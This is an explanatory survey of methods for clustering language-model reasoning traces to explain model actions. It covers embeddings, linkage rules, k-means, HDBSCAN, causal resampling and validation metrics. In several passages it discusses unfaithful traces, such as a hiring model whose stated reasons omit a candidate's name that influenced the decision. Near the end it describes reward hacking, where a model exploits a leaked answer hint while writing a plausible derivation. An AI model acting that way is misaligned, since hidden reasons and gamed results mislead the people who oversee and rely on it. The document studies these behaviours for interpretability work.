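# Clustering the reasoning traces of language models to explain their actions

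## Reasoning traces, and what it means for a step to drive an action

Clustering reasoning traces is a method for studying why a language model acts as it does. It applies to reasoning models, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines as models that developers have explicitly trained to reason at length in text before they act or answer. That text is the model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought. Researchers let a model write many traces for the same task, cut them into steps, group the steps by meaning, name the groups, and check which groups tend to occur with which final actions. They ultimately want to know which steps drive the action, but people use "drive" for several claims that need different evidence.

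Suppose a model screens job applicants. Its prompt, the text it receives, contains a job description, one résumé, and the question of whether the company should interview the candidate. The model writes thirty or so sentences about the résumé, then answers yes or no. Each sentence is a step, though some researchers divide the trace more finely, starting a new step with each new idea. The trace up to a chosen step is a prefix. One complete run, including both the trace and the decision, is a rollout. The outcome is the category of the final answer or action, in this case yes or no. For a model that can send emails, the categories might be "sends a threat" and "does not send a threat".

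### One prompt, many traces

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe the loop. A neural network takes the prompt and everything written so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampler draws one token at random from that distribution, the program adds it to the text, and the network starts again with the longer text. Nothing carries over from one round to the next except the text. (Real systems do store intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the text.)

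Because of the random draws, the same résumé can get a yes in one run and a no in the next. Small differences can also grow as the model writes. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a model for the current British head of state. The model may name Queen Elizabeth if it happens to write first that the year is 2021, or King Charles if it writes 2024.

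So a single trace is weak evidence. Suppose the model writes "her last role was more senior than this one" and then rejects the candidate. One trace can't show whether the model would have rejected her anyway, or whether it writes that sentence in most runs or in one out of fifty. For this reason, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that researchers should study the distribution of traces a prompt can produce, which they have to sample.

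The number of rollouts needed depends on the precision required. If the true rejection rate is 50%, ten rollouts estimate it with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and a hundred rollouts with a standard error of 5. Rare steps require more rollouts, because a sentence that appears in one trace out of twenty will turn up only about 25 times in 500 rollouts.

### Grouping steps by meaning

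Over 500 rollouts, a model will phrase the same idea in dozens of ways. "She may be overqualified" and "her last role was more senior than this one" share no words, so matching words won't group them. Researchers instead use embeddings, which are lists of numbers, typically several hundred long, that represent texts. An embedding model is a neural network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings.

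*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) made this practical for large collections. The earlier BERT network had to process two sentences together to compare them, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million comparisons and 65 hours. Sentence-BERT processes each sentence once, and the same search takes about five seconds. The speed matters because five hundred traces of thirty sentences make 15,000 steps.

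The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when one treats them as arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at a right angle and −1 for opposite ones. For example, u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while u and w = (−4, 3) give (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. For real sentences, *Semantic Textual Similarity*, from the documentation of the embedding library Sentence Transformers, lists a score of 0.89 for "The new movie is awesome" and "The new movie is so great", and −0.05 for the first sentence and "A woman watches TV".

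Two sentences can have a high similarity score and still contradict each other. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, took an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness, changed "withhold" to "administer", and measured a similarity of 0.96 between the two versions. Clustering could similarly group "she has enough experience" with "she does not have enough experience", although they presumably push the hiring decision in opposite directions. The size of the problem depends on the embedding model. In Frias's tests, which used small sets of sentences, the better models separated reversals from paraphrases far more reliably than the worst. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the field's definition of similarity, which is based mainly on shared topic and does not account for negation.

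A clustering algorithm puts steps whose embeddings lie close together into the same cluster. A person or a second language model then reads some of the steps in each cluster and gives the cluster a behavioural label, such as "notes overqualification" or "plans the answer". The label can be wrong about what the sentences have in common, and even an accurate label only describes the text, not how those sentences affect the decision.

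### Association, prediction and causation

Write C for the "notes overqualification" cluster and A for the outcome of interest, here a rejection. Suppose the model screens one résumé 1,000 times and rejects the candidate 600 times. A step from C appears in 300 of the 600 rejections and in 60 of the 400 acceptances. This is an association:

P(C appears | A) = 0.50 > P(C appears | not A) = 0.15

The rejection rate is 83% in traces with such a step and 47% in traces without one. A researcher can establish this from finished rollouts alone.

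Prediction concerns a trace that is still unfinished. Let F(i) stand for everything else a forecaster knows after i steps, for instance which other clusters have appeared. The claim is then

P(A | F(i), C seen by step i) ≠ P(A | F(i), C not seen by step i)

and the practical test is whether using C makes forecasts more accurate on new rollouts. The association above doesn't guarantee that it will. If the model mostly brings up overqualification in its last sentence, the step comes too late to help anyone at step ten. If C nearly always accompanies some other cluster that the forecaster has already counted, it adds nothing. And a step can be an excellent predictor while causing nothing at all: "I should word the refusal politely" all but announces a rejection, but the model had settled on the rejection before it wrote the sentence.

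For a causal claim, the question is how the chance of A changes when the model writes the step and everything before it stays the same. Define

V(i) = P(A | prompt, steps 1 to i)

as the probability that the model ends in A if it continues from that prefix. Computing V(i) exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation. Researchers estimate it by resampling: they let the model continue N times from the prefix and take the share of continuations that end in A. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, who call this quantity the potential when A is a correct answer, use N = 128. The effect of writing step i is

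V(i) − V(i−1)

and the average of this difference over all the steps in C is the cluster effect. Now go back to the 360 traces that mention overqualification, and suppose each does so once. If the rejection chance averages 83% just before the sentence and 83% just after it, the cluster effect is zero. The gap between 83% and 47% is still perfectly real. It exists because the model tends to write the sentence when it is already heading for a rejection.

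V(i−1) also covers the runs in which the model would have made the same point in slightly different words, and this usually shrinks the difference. A sharper comparison sets the step s against an alternative s′ of different meaning:

P(A | prefix, do(step i = s)) − P(A | prefix, do(step i = s′))

The do( ) notation comes from the causal calculus of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that the researcher inserts the sentence into the trace instead of waiting for the model to write it.

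Even V can mislead a researcher who looks only at traces that ended in A. Bachmann and colleagues prove that among traces that reach the correct answer, the average chance of reaching it never falls from one token to the next, and the same holds for any outcome. Suppose the chance of rejection is 50%, and the next step moves it to 80% or 20% equally often. The average over all traces is still 50%. But four out of five traces that end in rejection went through the 80% branch, so their average after the step is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The step seems to raise the chance of rejection by 18 points only because the researcher selected traces that ended in rejection. An estimate of a cluster's effect therefore has to include traces that ended differently.

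### The causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one thing to another means that the first influences the second. In the graph of a rollout, the prompt has arrows to every step and to the action, and each step has arrows to all later steps and to the action. Each step also receives an arrow from the sampler's random draws, which are independent of one another. Chatzi and colleagues formalise the same structure at the level of tokens.

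The graph shows how a step can be correlated with an action without affecting it. Suppose step 3 in some runs is "this is a junior position". That sentence makes a remark about overqualification at step 9 more likely, and it also makes rejection more likely by another route, perhaps through worries about salary. Step 9 and rejection will then be correlated even if step 9 has no effect on the decision. The prompt can create the same kind of correlation when researchers pool many résumés, since senior candidates may draw both more remarks about seniority and more rejections. Using one fixed prompt removes confounding by the prompt, but not by earlier steps.

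The network's internal computation also belongs in the graph. To produce each token, the network computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, but it outputs only the token. Korbak and colleagues argue that in the Transformer architecture, which nearly all leading models use, a long enough chain of serial reasoning has to pass through the trace, which acts as working memory. Some of the reasoning on hard tasks must therefore be in the text, though other relevant reasoning may stay in the activations. So the graph needs arrows from the prompt and the earlier steps to the internal computation, and from the internal computation to the later steps and the action. For example, a leaning towards rejection could form in the activations while the network processes the résumé, and cause both the sentence about overqualification and the rejection, even if no step mentions the leaning.

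Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, call this structure a common cause. The instruction influences the answer, and the written reasoning only explains an answer the model has already reached. In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. In a full connection, both the instruction and the reasoning affect the answer directly. Fu, Bao and colleagues treat the written reasoning as one block, but a single trace may well mix these structures, for example if an early sentence influences the answer and a later one only justifies it.

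A hidden common cause would normally be very bad news for causal inference. Here it is manageable, because the activations contain no randomness of their own. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, model the internal representation as a deterministic function of the text so far, with all the randomness in the sampling. If a researcher holds the prompt and the prefix fixed word for word, any hidden leaning is fixed as well. What the model writes next then varies only with the sampler, as if by lottery, and so

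P(A | prefix, step i = s) = P(A | prefix, do(step i = s))

This equality makes resampling useful. It may not hold when the researcher fixes only part of the information in the prefix, such as the list of clusters seen so far, because two prefixes with the same clusters can lead to the same action with different probabilities.

Such an effect is also limited as evidence about a particular run. Pearl distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that an intervention only yields new samples. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue with new random draws, it may thank the user for asking, whereas a replay with the original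 draws produces the statement that purple is the colour of lavender. Such a replay requires an assumption about how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens, and samplers with identical probabilities can give different replays. A 20-point effect therefore supports the claim that the sentence raised the chance of rejection by 20 points, but it doesn't show that this candidate would have got her interview in this run without the sentence.

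### Whether a step states the real reason

A trace is faithful if it states the factors that shaped the outcome. Macar and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from causal influence, since text can change what a model does without giving a straightforward account of the computation behind it. For example, the hiring model might write about overqualification more often when the résumé carries a woman's name, and that sentence might raise the chance of rejection. A researcher could then correctly measure a real cluster effect. But the trace would still be unfaithful if it never mentioned the name, because the name helped produce the sentence.

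It can go the other way too. Suppose the job requires a licence that the candidate lacks, and the model would reject anyone without it. By the time it writes "she does not have the licence", the rejection chance may already be 100%, so V(i) − V(i−1) is zero, although the sentence names exactly what decided the case. To find out whether the licence mattered, a researcher has to change the résumé:

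P(A | do(licence absent)) − P(A | do(licence present))

If this difference is large and the trace mentions the licence, the trace is faithful on that point, no matter how much effect the sentence itself has.

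## Turning traces into labelled clusters

To test whether remarks about overqualification go with rejections, researchers first have to find which of the 500 traces contain such a remark. They sample the traces, cut them into steps, and embed, cluster and label those steps. Then they rewrite each trace as a sequence of clusters. Their choices at each stage affect every later claim. For example, if half of the steps in a cluster raise the chance of rejection by 30 percentage points and the other half lower it by 30, the cluster's average effect is zero, however carefully researchers measure it.

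A method called semantic step clustering goes through all of these stages. It compresses many traces of a single prompt into one graph, whose nodes are clusters of similar steps.

### Sampling traces and cutting them into steps

The method starts with 1,000 traces that one model wrote for one prompt. Its developers mostly used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and short puzzles, such as how many waffles you have to eat before the rest fit into a box. Because the traces all respond to the same prompt, much of their content is repeated.

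Other researchers pool traces from many prompts. *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) uses 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight benchmarks to look for a vocabulary of reasoning moves that holds across models and subjects. Pooling is riskier for explaining a particular decision, because differences between prompts can confound the comparison.

The easiest way to split a trace is at the punctuation, as *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) does. But one sentence can hold several ideas. "She has no licence, but she could get one within a month, so an interview still makes sense" would get a single embedding, somewhere between three topics. Semantic step clustering therefore splits the text with a hand-written decision tree, which is meant to give each step a single function, such as stating a fact, checking a condition, repeating part of the question or proposing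 an answer. The tree has extra rules for text that contains calculations. In the developers' tests, however, clusters of whole sentences predicted answers about as well as clusters of these steps.

The model can also be prompted to mark its own steps. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tell models to solve a problem step by step, then split the response at markers such as "Step 1:". Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, require every step to begin with such a marker on a new line, and *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) asks for the steps in a machine-readable format. This makes the trace trivial to split, but a model that has to number its steps may reason differently from one that writes freely, so findings about numbered traces may not hold for the model's normal traces.

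### Merging steps without semantic drift

The next stage uses paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2, a Sentence-BERT embedding model, to turn each step into a list of 768 numbers. It then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of steps, which would be about 112 million pairs for the 15,000 steps in 500 hiring traces.

Agglomerative clustering starts with each step in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until no pair's similarity reaches a chosen threshold, so the threshold determines the number of clusters. The researcher also has to define similarity between clusters, since two clusters of ten steps each have 100 pairwise similarities between their steps.

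The first version of semantic step clustering merged any two steps whose embeddings were close enough, which amounts to counting only the closest pair. The result was semantic drift, in which a chain of small changes in meaning joins steps that have little to do with each other. Consider three steps from the hiring traces:

- A: "Her last role was more senior than this one."
- B: "She may find this job too junior and get bored."
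- C: "She could leave within a year."

Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.82, B and C of 0.80, and A and C of only 0.41. Every rule merges A and B first. Whether C joins them depends on the rule and the threshold:

| Which similarity counts | Similarity of {A, B} to C | C joins at 0.75? | C joins at 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest pair (single linkage) | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| Average of all pairs (average linkage) | 0.605 | no | yes |
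| Least similar pair (complete linkage) | 0.41 | no | no |

If one close pair is enough to merge two clusters, all three steps end up in one cluster, and a fourth step about the cost of hiring a replacement could join them because it is close to C. A chain of such links can drift far. A cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, so the two ends of a chain with two such links can be 83 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.125. With three links, the similarity can be negative.

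Semantic step clustering now uses the least similar pair and a threshold of 0.75, which the developers tuned by hand. Any two steps in a first-stage cluster therefore have a similarity of at least 0.75. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which merges equivalent steps from different traces, uses the average of all pairs and a threshold of 0.55. At those settings, A, B and C would form one cluster. The two thresholds aren't strictly comparable, because embedding models differ in how high they score the same pair of sentences.

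The strict rule also has drawbacks. B and C are now in different clusters although their similarity is 0.80. If they had scored 0.83, the algorithm would have merged them first and left A out, so the border between two clusters can depend on a similarity difference of 0.01. If the cluster containing B is associated with rejections, it's worth checking that the association holds at a slightly different threshold. Strict rules also split one idea across several clusters. If the 360 remarks about overqualification end up in six clusters of 60, the standard error on a rejection rate near 50% rises from 2.6 to 6.5 percentage points.

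A second stage tries to bring together paraphrases that the first stage left in separate clusters. For each pair of clusters with a high enough average similarity, the program prompts GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, with a few sentences from each cluster and the question of whether to merge them. If the answer is yes, the program links the pair. Merging every linked pair would bring drift back at the level of clusters, as happened in the early version. The program therefore applies the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding tightly connected groups in a network, and merges a group only if it contains at least half of its possible links. For example, five clusters in a chain, each linked only to its neighbours, have four of ten possible links, so they don't all merge.

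The judge can join clusters but can't split them, so it doesn't help with negation. If the first stage puts "she has the licence" and "she does not have the licence" in the same cluster, the judge never compares them.

### K-means and HDBSCAN

K-means requires the number of clusters, k, in advance. It places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each step to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its steps, and repeats the last two operations until the assignments settle. Distance here is ordinary straight-line distance. For embeddings of length 1, this ranks pairs exactly as cosine similarity does, because

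|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

Every step goes into a cluster, even if it resembles no other step. If an idea appears in only 25 of 15,000 steps and k is 7, those steps will almost certainly end up in some large cluster, because a centre placed on 25 steps barely reduces the total distance. That's fine for a report on typical reasoning, but it may not be for finding out what drives an action, since the rare remark could be the one that changes the decision.

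Nobody has a principled way to choose k, the number of clusters. Yu and colleagues use 5, and Wei and colleagues use 7. Lee and colleagues try every value from 6 to 11 and keep the one whose clusters agree best with Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgements, which is also 7. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, set k to about the square root of the number of steps, so a trace of 36 steps gets six clusters. They cluster each trace separately because they only need the shape of that trace's reasoning as a training signal. Comparing traces requires clustering the steps of all traces together, because otherwise cluster 3 in one trace won't correspond to cluster 3 in another.

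HDBSCAN looks for regions where embeddings are dense. It measures how far each step is from its nearest neighbours, then links steps into a hierarchy in which steps from sparse regions join last. It discards groups below a minimum size and keeps those that persist over a wide range of densities. The researcher sets the minimum size, and the number of clusters depends on the data. HDBSCAN labels steps in sparse regions as noise instead of assigning them to a cluster. *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* runs HDBSCAN on every sentence of its traces to find "modes" of reasoning, such as calculating total costs. Wang and colleagues keep k-means for mathematics but prefer HDBSCAN for open-ended tasks, where the steps are more varied, partly because it can find clusters of irregular shape. Its clusters can still drift, because the two ends of a long cluster can hold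 very different steps if the space between them is densely filled.

HDBSCAN can label most of the data as noise. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door, and clustered the sentences of its reasoning by the model's internal activations. HDBSCAN left 77.1% of the sentences without a cluster, while k-means, by design, assigned all of them. We can't tell from this percentage alone whether most of the sentences really don't fall into groups, which would make the k-means boundaries fairly arbitrary, or whether HDBSCAN's settings were too strict for these data.

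Noise also distorts comparisons between traces. In the earlier example of 1,000 hiring traces, the rejection rate was 83% among the 360 that mention overqualification and 47% among the rest. If HDBSCAN leaves out a random half of these remarks as noise, 180 traces with a remark move into the group "without" one. The rejection rate in that group rises to 55%, and the gap shrinks from 36 percentage points to 28. Wang and colleagues avoid unassigned steps by collecting a trace's noise in one extra cluster, but those steps may have nothing in common except being unusual.

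Agglomerative clustering with a strict rule seems the best fit for explaining decisions on a single prompt, because it keeps rare ideas separate and its threshold is easy to interpret. Its main weakness is that it scatters paraphrases across clusters, but anyone who reads the clusters can see this, whereas a rare idea inside one of seven huge clusters is easy to miss.

### Embedding the text or the model's hidden states

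A text embedding model reads each step on its own, so "That rules it out" gets the same embedding whether "it" is the candidate or the salary concern. Researchers can instead use the reasoning model's hidden states, which are the activations it computes for each token. These depend on everything before the token, so the same sentence can have different hidden states in different traces. They might also reflect a leaning towards rejection that doesn't appear in the text. Researchers can only get hidden states for models whose weights they can run themselves.

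A step has one set of hidden states per token, and these must be reduced to a single list of numbers. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* uses the activation at the last token of each sentence. In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) average over all tokens, weighting each by the inverse of its probability, so a token the model gave a 5% chance counts ten times as much as one it gave 50%. The idea is that unexpected words carry more of the content.

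Yu and colleagues do something more elaborate, which they call a spectral embedding. They run three small instruction-tuned models, with two to seven billion parameters, on mathematics, trivia and commonsense questions. For step t, let X_t be a table with one row per token and one column for each of 128 numbers that summarise the token's hidden state. They multiply the table by itself and add the results for all steps so far:

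M_t = X_1ᵀX_1 + X_2ᵀX_2 + … + X_tᵀX_t

The embedding of step t is the list of the 64 largest eigenvalues of M_t. Each eigenvalue measures how far the token vectors extend, in total, along one of their main directions. K-means then sorts these embeddings into five clusters.

The eigenvalues don't record which way the token vectors point, although the direction usually carries most of the meaning. For example, a first step with two tokens whose vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 1) has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and so does a step with the vectors (0, 3) and (1, 0). If a second step adds one token, (2, 0), to the first example, the eigenvalues become 13 and 1. Because M_t is a running total, eigenvalues can only stay the same or grow from one step to the next, whatever the step is about. How far they move from their starting values therefore depends heavily on how much the model has written so far.

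The clusters therefore probably track, at least partly, the position of a step in the trace. The results of Yu and colleagues fit this. For Llama, one of the three models, the earliest cluster has an average position of about 1.2 and the next one about 1.6 to 2.1, across questions about social situations, common sense and school arithmetic. Yu and colleagues read this stable order as a sign that the clusters capture real phases of reasoning, such as framing the problem and then evaluating the options. The clusters may reflect both position and phase, since reasoning does have phases. But clusters based only on the step number would show the same stable order, so the order is poor evidence that the clusters capture meaning.

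Wei and colleagues reuse this embedding with seven clusters, on 800 questions per model for most datasets, to compare how hard models "work" on different kinds of step. They describe the clusters as setup at the beginning, retrieval and comparison in the middle, and synthesis at the end, which again is what position alone would produce. One could test whether position explains the clusters by clustering the steps by position alone and counting how many change cluster. Elsewhere in the paper, they refuse to compare eigenvalues between two layers of a network because the eigenvalues may belong to different directions in each. The clustering compares eigenvalues between steps, so a similar objection seems to apply to it.

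*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* departs further from ordinary clustering. It assumes that the model is in one of K hidden conditions at every step, that a condition tends to last for several steps, and that each condition has its own rule for how the activations change from one step to the next. A fitting procedure then infers which condition best explains each stretch of the trace. Two steps are grouped together if the activations change in a similar way after them, even if the steps are far apart.

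Clusters of hidden states are harder to test causally than clusters of text, and better embeddings won't change that. A researcher can insert the sentence "she may be overqualified" into a trace and let the model continue, but whether that sentence falls into a given hidden-state cluster also depends on the prefix. If such a cluster predicts rejection, it may be picking out prefixes from which the model was already going to reject. Text clusters can predict rejection for the same reason, but with those the researcher knows which sentence to insert to check.

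### Labels found afterwards and labels fixed beforehand

So far a cluster is just a numbered group. In semantic step clustering, its label is the idea that its steps share. Okcu and colleagues also added their labels only after the clustering, and Yu and colleagues summarised the steps in each cluster by hand. Yu and colleagues' labels show how loose such summaries can be. Among Llama's clusters for social questions, "answer synthesis" ranks third of five by position and "scenario description" ranks fourth. Taken literally, these labels would mean that Llama describes the scenario after it has put the answer together.

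Labels are more trustworthy as evidence if they are made without using the outcomes. Someone who knows that a cluster is common in rejections may well read its sentences as "finds fault with the candidate". Lee and colleagues form their clusters without using information about whether answers are right.

Their clusters also describe a different aspect of a step, its opening words. They embed only the first three words of a sentence, and only if this opening consists of common words and appears in at least 100 traces and at least three datasets. That leaves 5,464 openings, which k-means sorts into seven groups with names such as "backtracking" (openings like "wait, no") and "hypothesizing" ("so perhaps"). Labelling a new trace then requires only a dictionary lookup, which takes less than a millisecond. But "Wait, let me check the licence" and "Wait, let me check the salary" get the same label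 because they have the same opening, so the labels are useful for studying how often a model backtracks but wouldn't tell a company why its model rejected someone.

Clustering is unnecessary when the labels are fixed beforehand. In *PRISM* (2026), a language model sorts each step into one of four categories: setup and retrieval, analysis and computation, uncertainty and verification, or final answer. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) takes its categories from a theory of how people solve mathematical problems, and contrasts them with a finer scheme of 28 elements. In *Reasoning Consensus*, a language model marks each step as planning, fact, reasoning or conclusion, and the program also clusters the steps by embedding.

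Fixed labels mean the same thing for every prompt and model, so results are easy to compare. But they can't reveal a kind of step that nobody thought of, and they are usually too coarse to explain a decision. In *PRISM*'s scheme, "she lacks the licence" and "she may be overqualified" would probably both count as analysis. Clusters from a single prompt separate these two statements, but they can't be reused for the next prompt.

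### Traces as paths through the clusters

Once every step has a cluster, a trace becomes a path, such as 12, 4, 4, 31, 7, reject. Combining the paths of all the traces gives a graph, with an arrow from one cluster to another if the second directly follows the first in any trace. On the six puzzles used to validate semantic step clustering, the average trace went from 316 tokens to 33 nodes, and the graphs took up about one thirty-fifth as much space as the original text. The graphs still contain enough information to predict the model's answers to some extent. But they are hard to read by eye, and a drawing of 100 traces for a riddle about brothers and sisters shows no obvious structure.

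Paths can also record how steps depend on each other. In *Reasoning Consensus*, a language model links each step to the earlier steps that serve as its premises, so a conclusion in sentence 20 can link directly to a fact in sentence 3. These links are the language model's interpretation of the argument, and the reasoning model may not have actually used the fact.

The usual way to summarise many paths is a Markov chain, a model in which the next cluster depends only on the current one. Yu and colleagues estimate it by counting. If C_ij is the number of times that cluster j directly follows cluster i, then

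P_ij = C_ij / (C_i1 + C_i2 + … + C_ik)

If "notes overqualification" occurs 40 times and "mentions salary" comes next in 30 of those cases, the transition probability is 0.75. The chain ignores everything before the current cluster, which is a strong assumption for text in which a remark on line 2 can matter on line 20. *PRISM* lets the next category depend on the last m categories. With four categories, three steps of memory require only 4³ × 4 = 256 probabilities. With 200 clusters, two steps would require eight million, far more than 1,000 traces can support.

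The order and repetition of steps can matter even when the steps are similar. Fang and colleagues clustered the reasoning steps of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on competition mathematics, adding a step to a cluster when its similarity to the cluster's centre exceeded 0.7. They kept either only the earliest or only the latest step from each cluster, then fed the shortened trace back to the model with the question and answer. Keeping the latest steps left the model's internal representation of the answer closer to the one produced with the full trace than keeping the earliest did. Both shortened traces contain the same clusters, so a list of the clusters in each trace would miss this difference.

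### Clustering whole strategies by keyword

Individual steps are often too small to show a model's strategy. A model can solve a quadratic equation by factoring, completing the square or using the formula, and each of these takes many steps. Semantic step clustering therefore has a companion method, algorithmic step clustering, which identifies the strategy the model is following at each point.

The researchers first tried to have a language model label the traces directly, but the results were brittle, and keywords worked better. A strong model, such as Google's Gemini 3, reads about 100 of the 1,000 traces, lists the main strategies, and gives words or phrases typical of each. A program then searches every trace for these cues. A step with a cue gets the label of that strategy, as do the steps after it, up to the next cue. A strategy counts only if it lasts at least a couple of sentences.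 The labels are fixed before the program sorts the steps, though they come from traces of the same prompt and not from a general theory.

This can reveal two strategies for the "hex" problem, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. One is to convert the number to decimal, which gives 419,430. This lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so the number has 19 binary digits. The other is to replace each base-16 digit with four binary digits, which gives 20 digits. But 6 is 0110 in binary, so the leading zero drops out, leaving 19.

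Even when there are only two strategies, many traces switch back and forth between them. If the strategies are labelled 0 and 1, some traces follow the path 0, 1, 0, and others follow 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 or a longer path. The model often seems to switch in order to check a result it has already reached with the other strategy. On an algebra problem, gpt-oss-20b's traces tend to reach the same final arithmetic and then return to an earlier method to check it, while traces from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 mostly alternate between two methods and never use a shortcut through a quadratic equation.

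Keyword matching makes mistakes that embeddings might avoid. For example, it would label "Converting to decimal would take too long" as decimal conversion, even though the model is rejecting that strategy. Even when the labels are right, switching between strategies makes the answers harder to explain. If nearly all traces contain both strategies, knowing that a trace contains one of them doesn't help explain why it ends in 19 rather than 20. The researcher has to look at which strategy came first, or which one the model was following when it first wrote down the answer.

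## Testing whether the clusters and labels are sound

K-means will divide any set of steps into seven clusters, even if the steps don't fall into natural groups, and a language model will label all seven. Researchers therefore check whether the clusters are distinct and stable, and whether the labels fit.

### How separate the clusters are

The silhouette score compares a step's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. For step i, let a(i) be the average distance to the other steps in its cluster, and b(i) the average distance to the steps in the closest other cluster. Then

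s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

and the score of a clustering is the average of s(i) over all steps. A step with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. A step halfway between two clusters scores 0, and a step that is closer to another cluster than to its own has a negative score.

In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to help solve large logic puzzles made of true/false variables. The model writes one to three sentences of reasoning and then picks a variable, which splits the puzzle into two easier ones. To test whether these traces fall into groups, the researchers masked the numbers in 2,000 of them and represented each trace by its words and word pairs, giving more weight to rarer ones. They then ran k-means with every k from 3 to 10. The best silhouette score was very low, at 0.088 for k = 10. If every trace had exactly this score,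 its average distance to the other traces in its cluster would be 91% of its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster.

The clusters mostly followed recurring phrases, such as "clause frequency" or "setting true". They didn't recover the strategies that a judge (a language model that labels or grades text) had found in the model's traces. But these clusters were based on vocabulary, and clustering embeddings might separate the strategies better. The best number of clusters was also the largest one tested, so a higher number might have scored somewhat better.

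A high silhouette doesn't guarantee a useful cluster, because a compact, well-separated cluster can still mix sentences with their negations. Clusters with a low silhouette can still be useful, just as age bands predict many things even though people's ages don't fall into natural groups. But a low silhouette does mean that the borders between clusters are somewhat arbitrary, so any finding should still hold when the borders are moved.

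### Agreement with independent labels

Researchers can also compare the clusters with labels that someone assigned without seeing the clusters. Counting matches won't work, because cluster 3 has no fixed counterpart among the labels. Mutual information instead measures how much a step's cluster reveals about its label:

I(C; L) = Σ p(c, l) log₂ [ p(c, l) / (p(c) p(l)) ]

Here p(c, l) is the share of all steps that are in cluster c and have label l, and the sum runs over all pairs of clusters and labels. To put the result on a scale from 0 to 1, one divides it by the average entropy of the clusters and the labels, where H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c):

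NMI = 2 I(C; L) / (H(C) + H(L))

Normalised mutual information is 0 if the clusters and labels are unrelated and 1 if they are the same grouping under different names.

Normalized mutual information (NMI) can be low even when clusters predict labels fairly well. Suppose 100 steps form two clusters of 50. In the first, 40 steps are labeled "objection" and 10 are labeled "praise", and in the second the numbers are reversed. Guessing a step's label from its cluster would be right 80% of the time, but the NMI is only 0.28. So a low value, such as the mutual information of 0.131 that Okcu and colleagues report in their study of the grid-navigating model, can still reflect a real but loose relationship.

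NMI can also be too high for a bad clustering. If each of 1,000 steps is its own cluster and the steps are split evenly between two labels, the NMI is 0.18, even though no steps have been grouped together. An adjusted version subtracts the value expected by chance, which matters most when there are many small clusters.

### How far to trust a judge's labels

Clusters can only agree with labels as well as the labels agree with themselves. The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa:

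κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Two human experts and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge in Erata and colleagues' study, each chose a main strategy for the same 50 traces. The judge's kappa was 0.45 with one expert and 0.48 with the other. Between the two experts it was only 0.37, which, with the label counts they report, means that they agreed on about half of the traces.

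Erata and colleagues correctly conclude that the judge performs within the range of human disagreement, but the humans disagree so much that this standard is easy to meet. Their disagreement also suggests that many traces don't have one clear main strategy. The judge's instructions included five worked examples on which two human annotators had agreed. If those examples came from the same 50 traces, the judge's scores are slightly too high.

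Agreement with people can't show whether a label is true when people would make the same mistake. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared a judge with an experiment. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training through a loophole rather than by solving the task. In their mathematics and coding tasks, the prompt contained a hint that gave the solution away, such as the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. The model could use the hint and still write a plausible derivation. To find out whether it did, they swapped the correct hint for a wrong one and counted the response as honest if it was still correct and as a hack if it failed.

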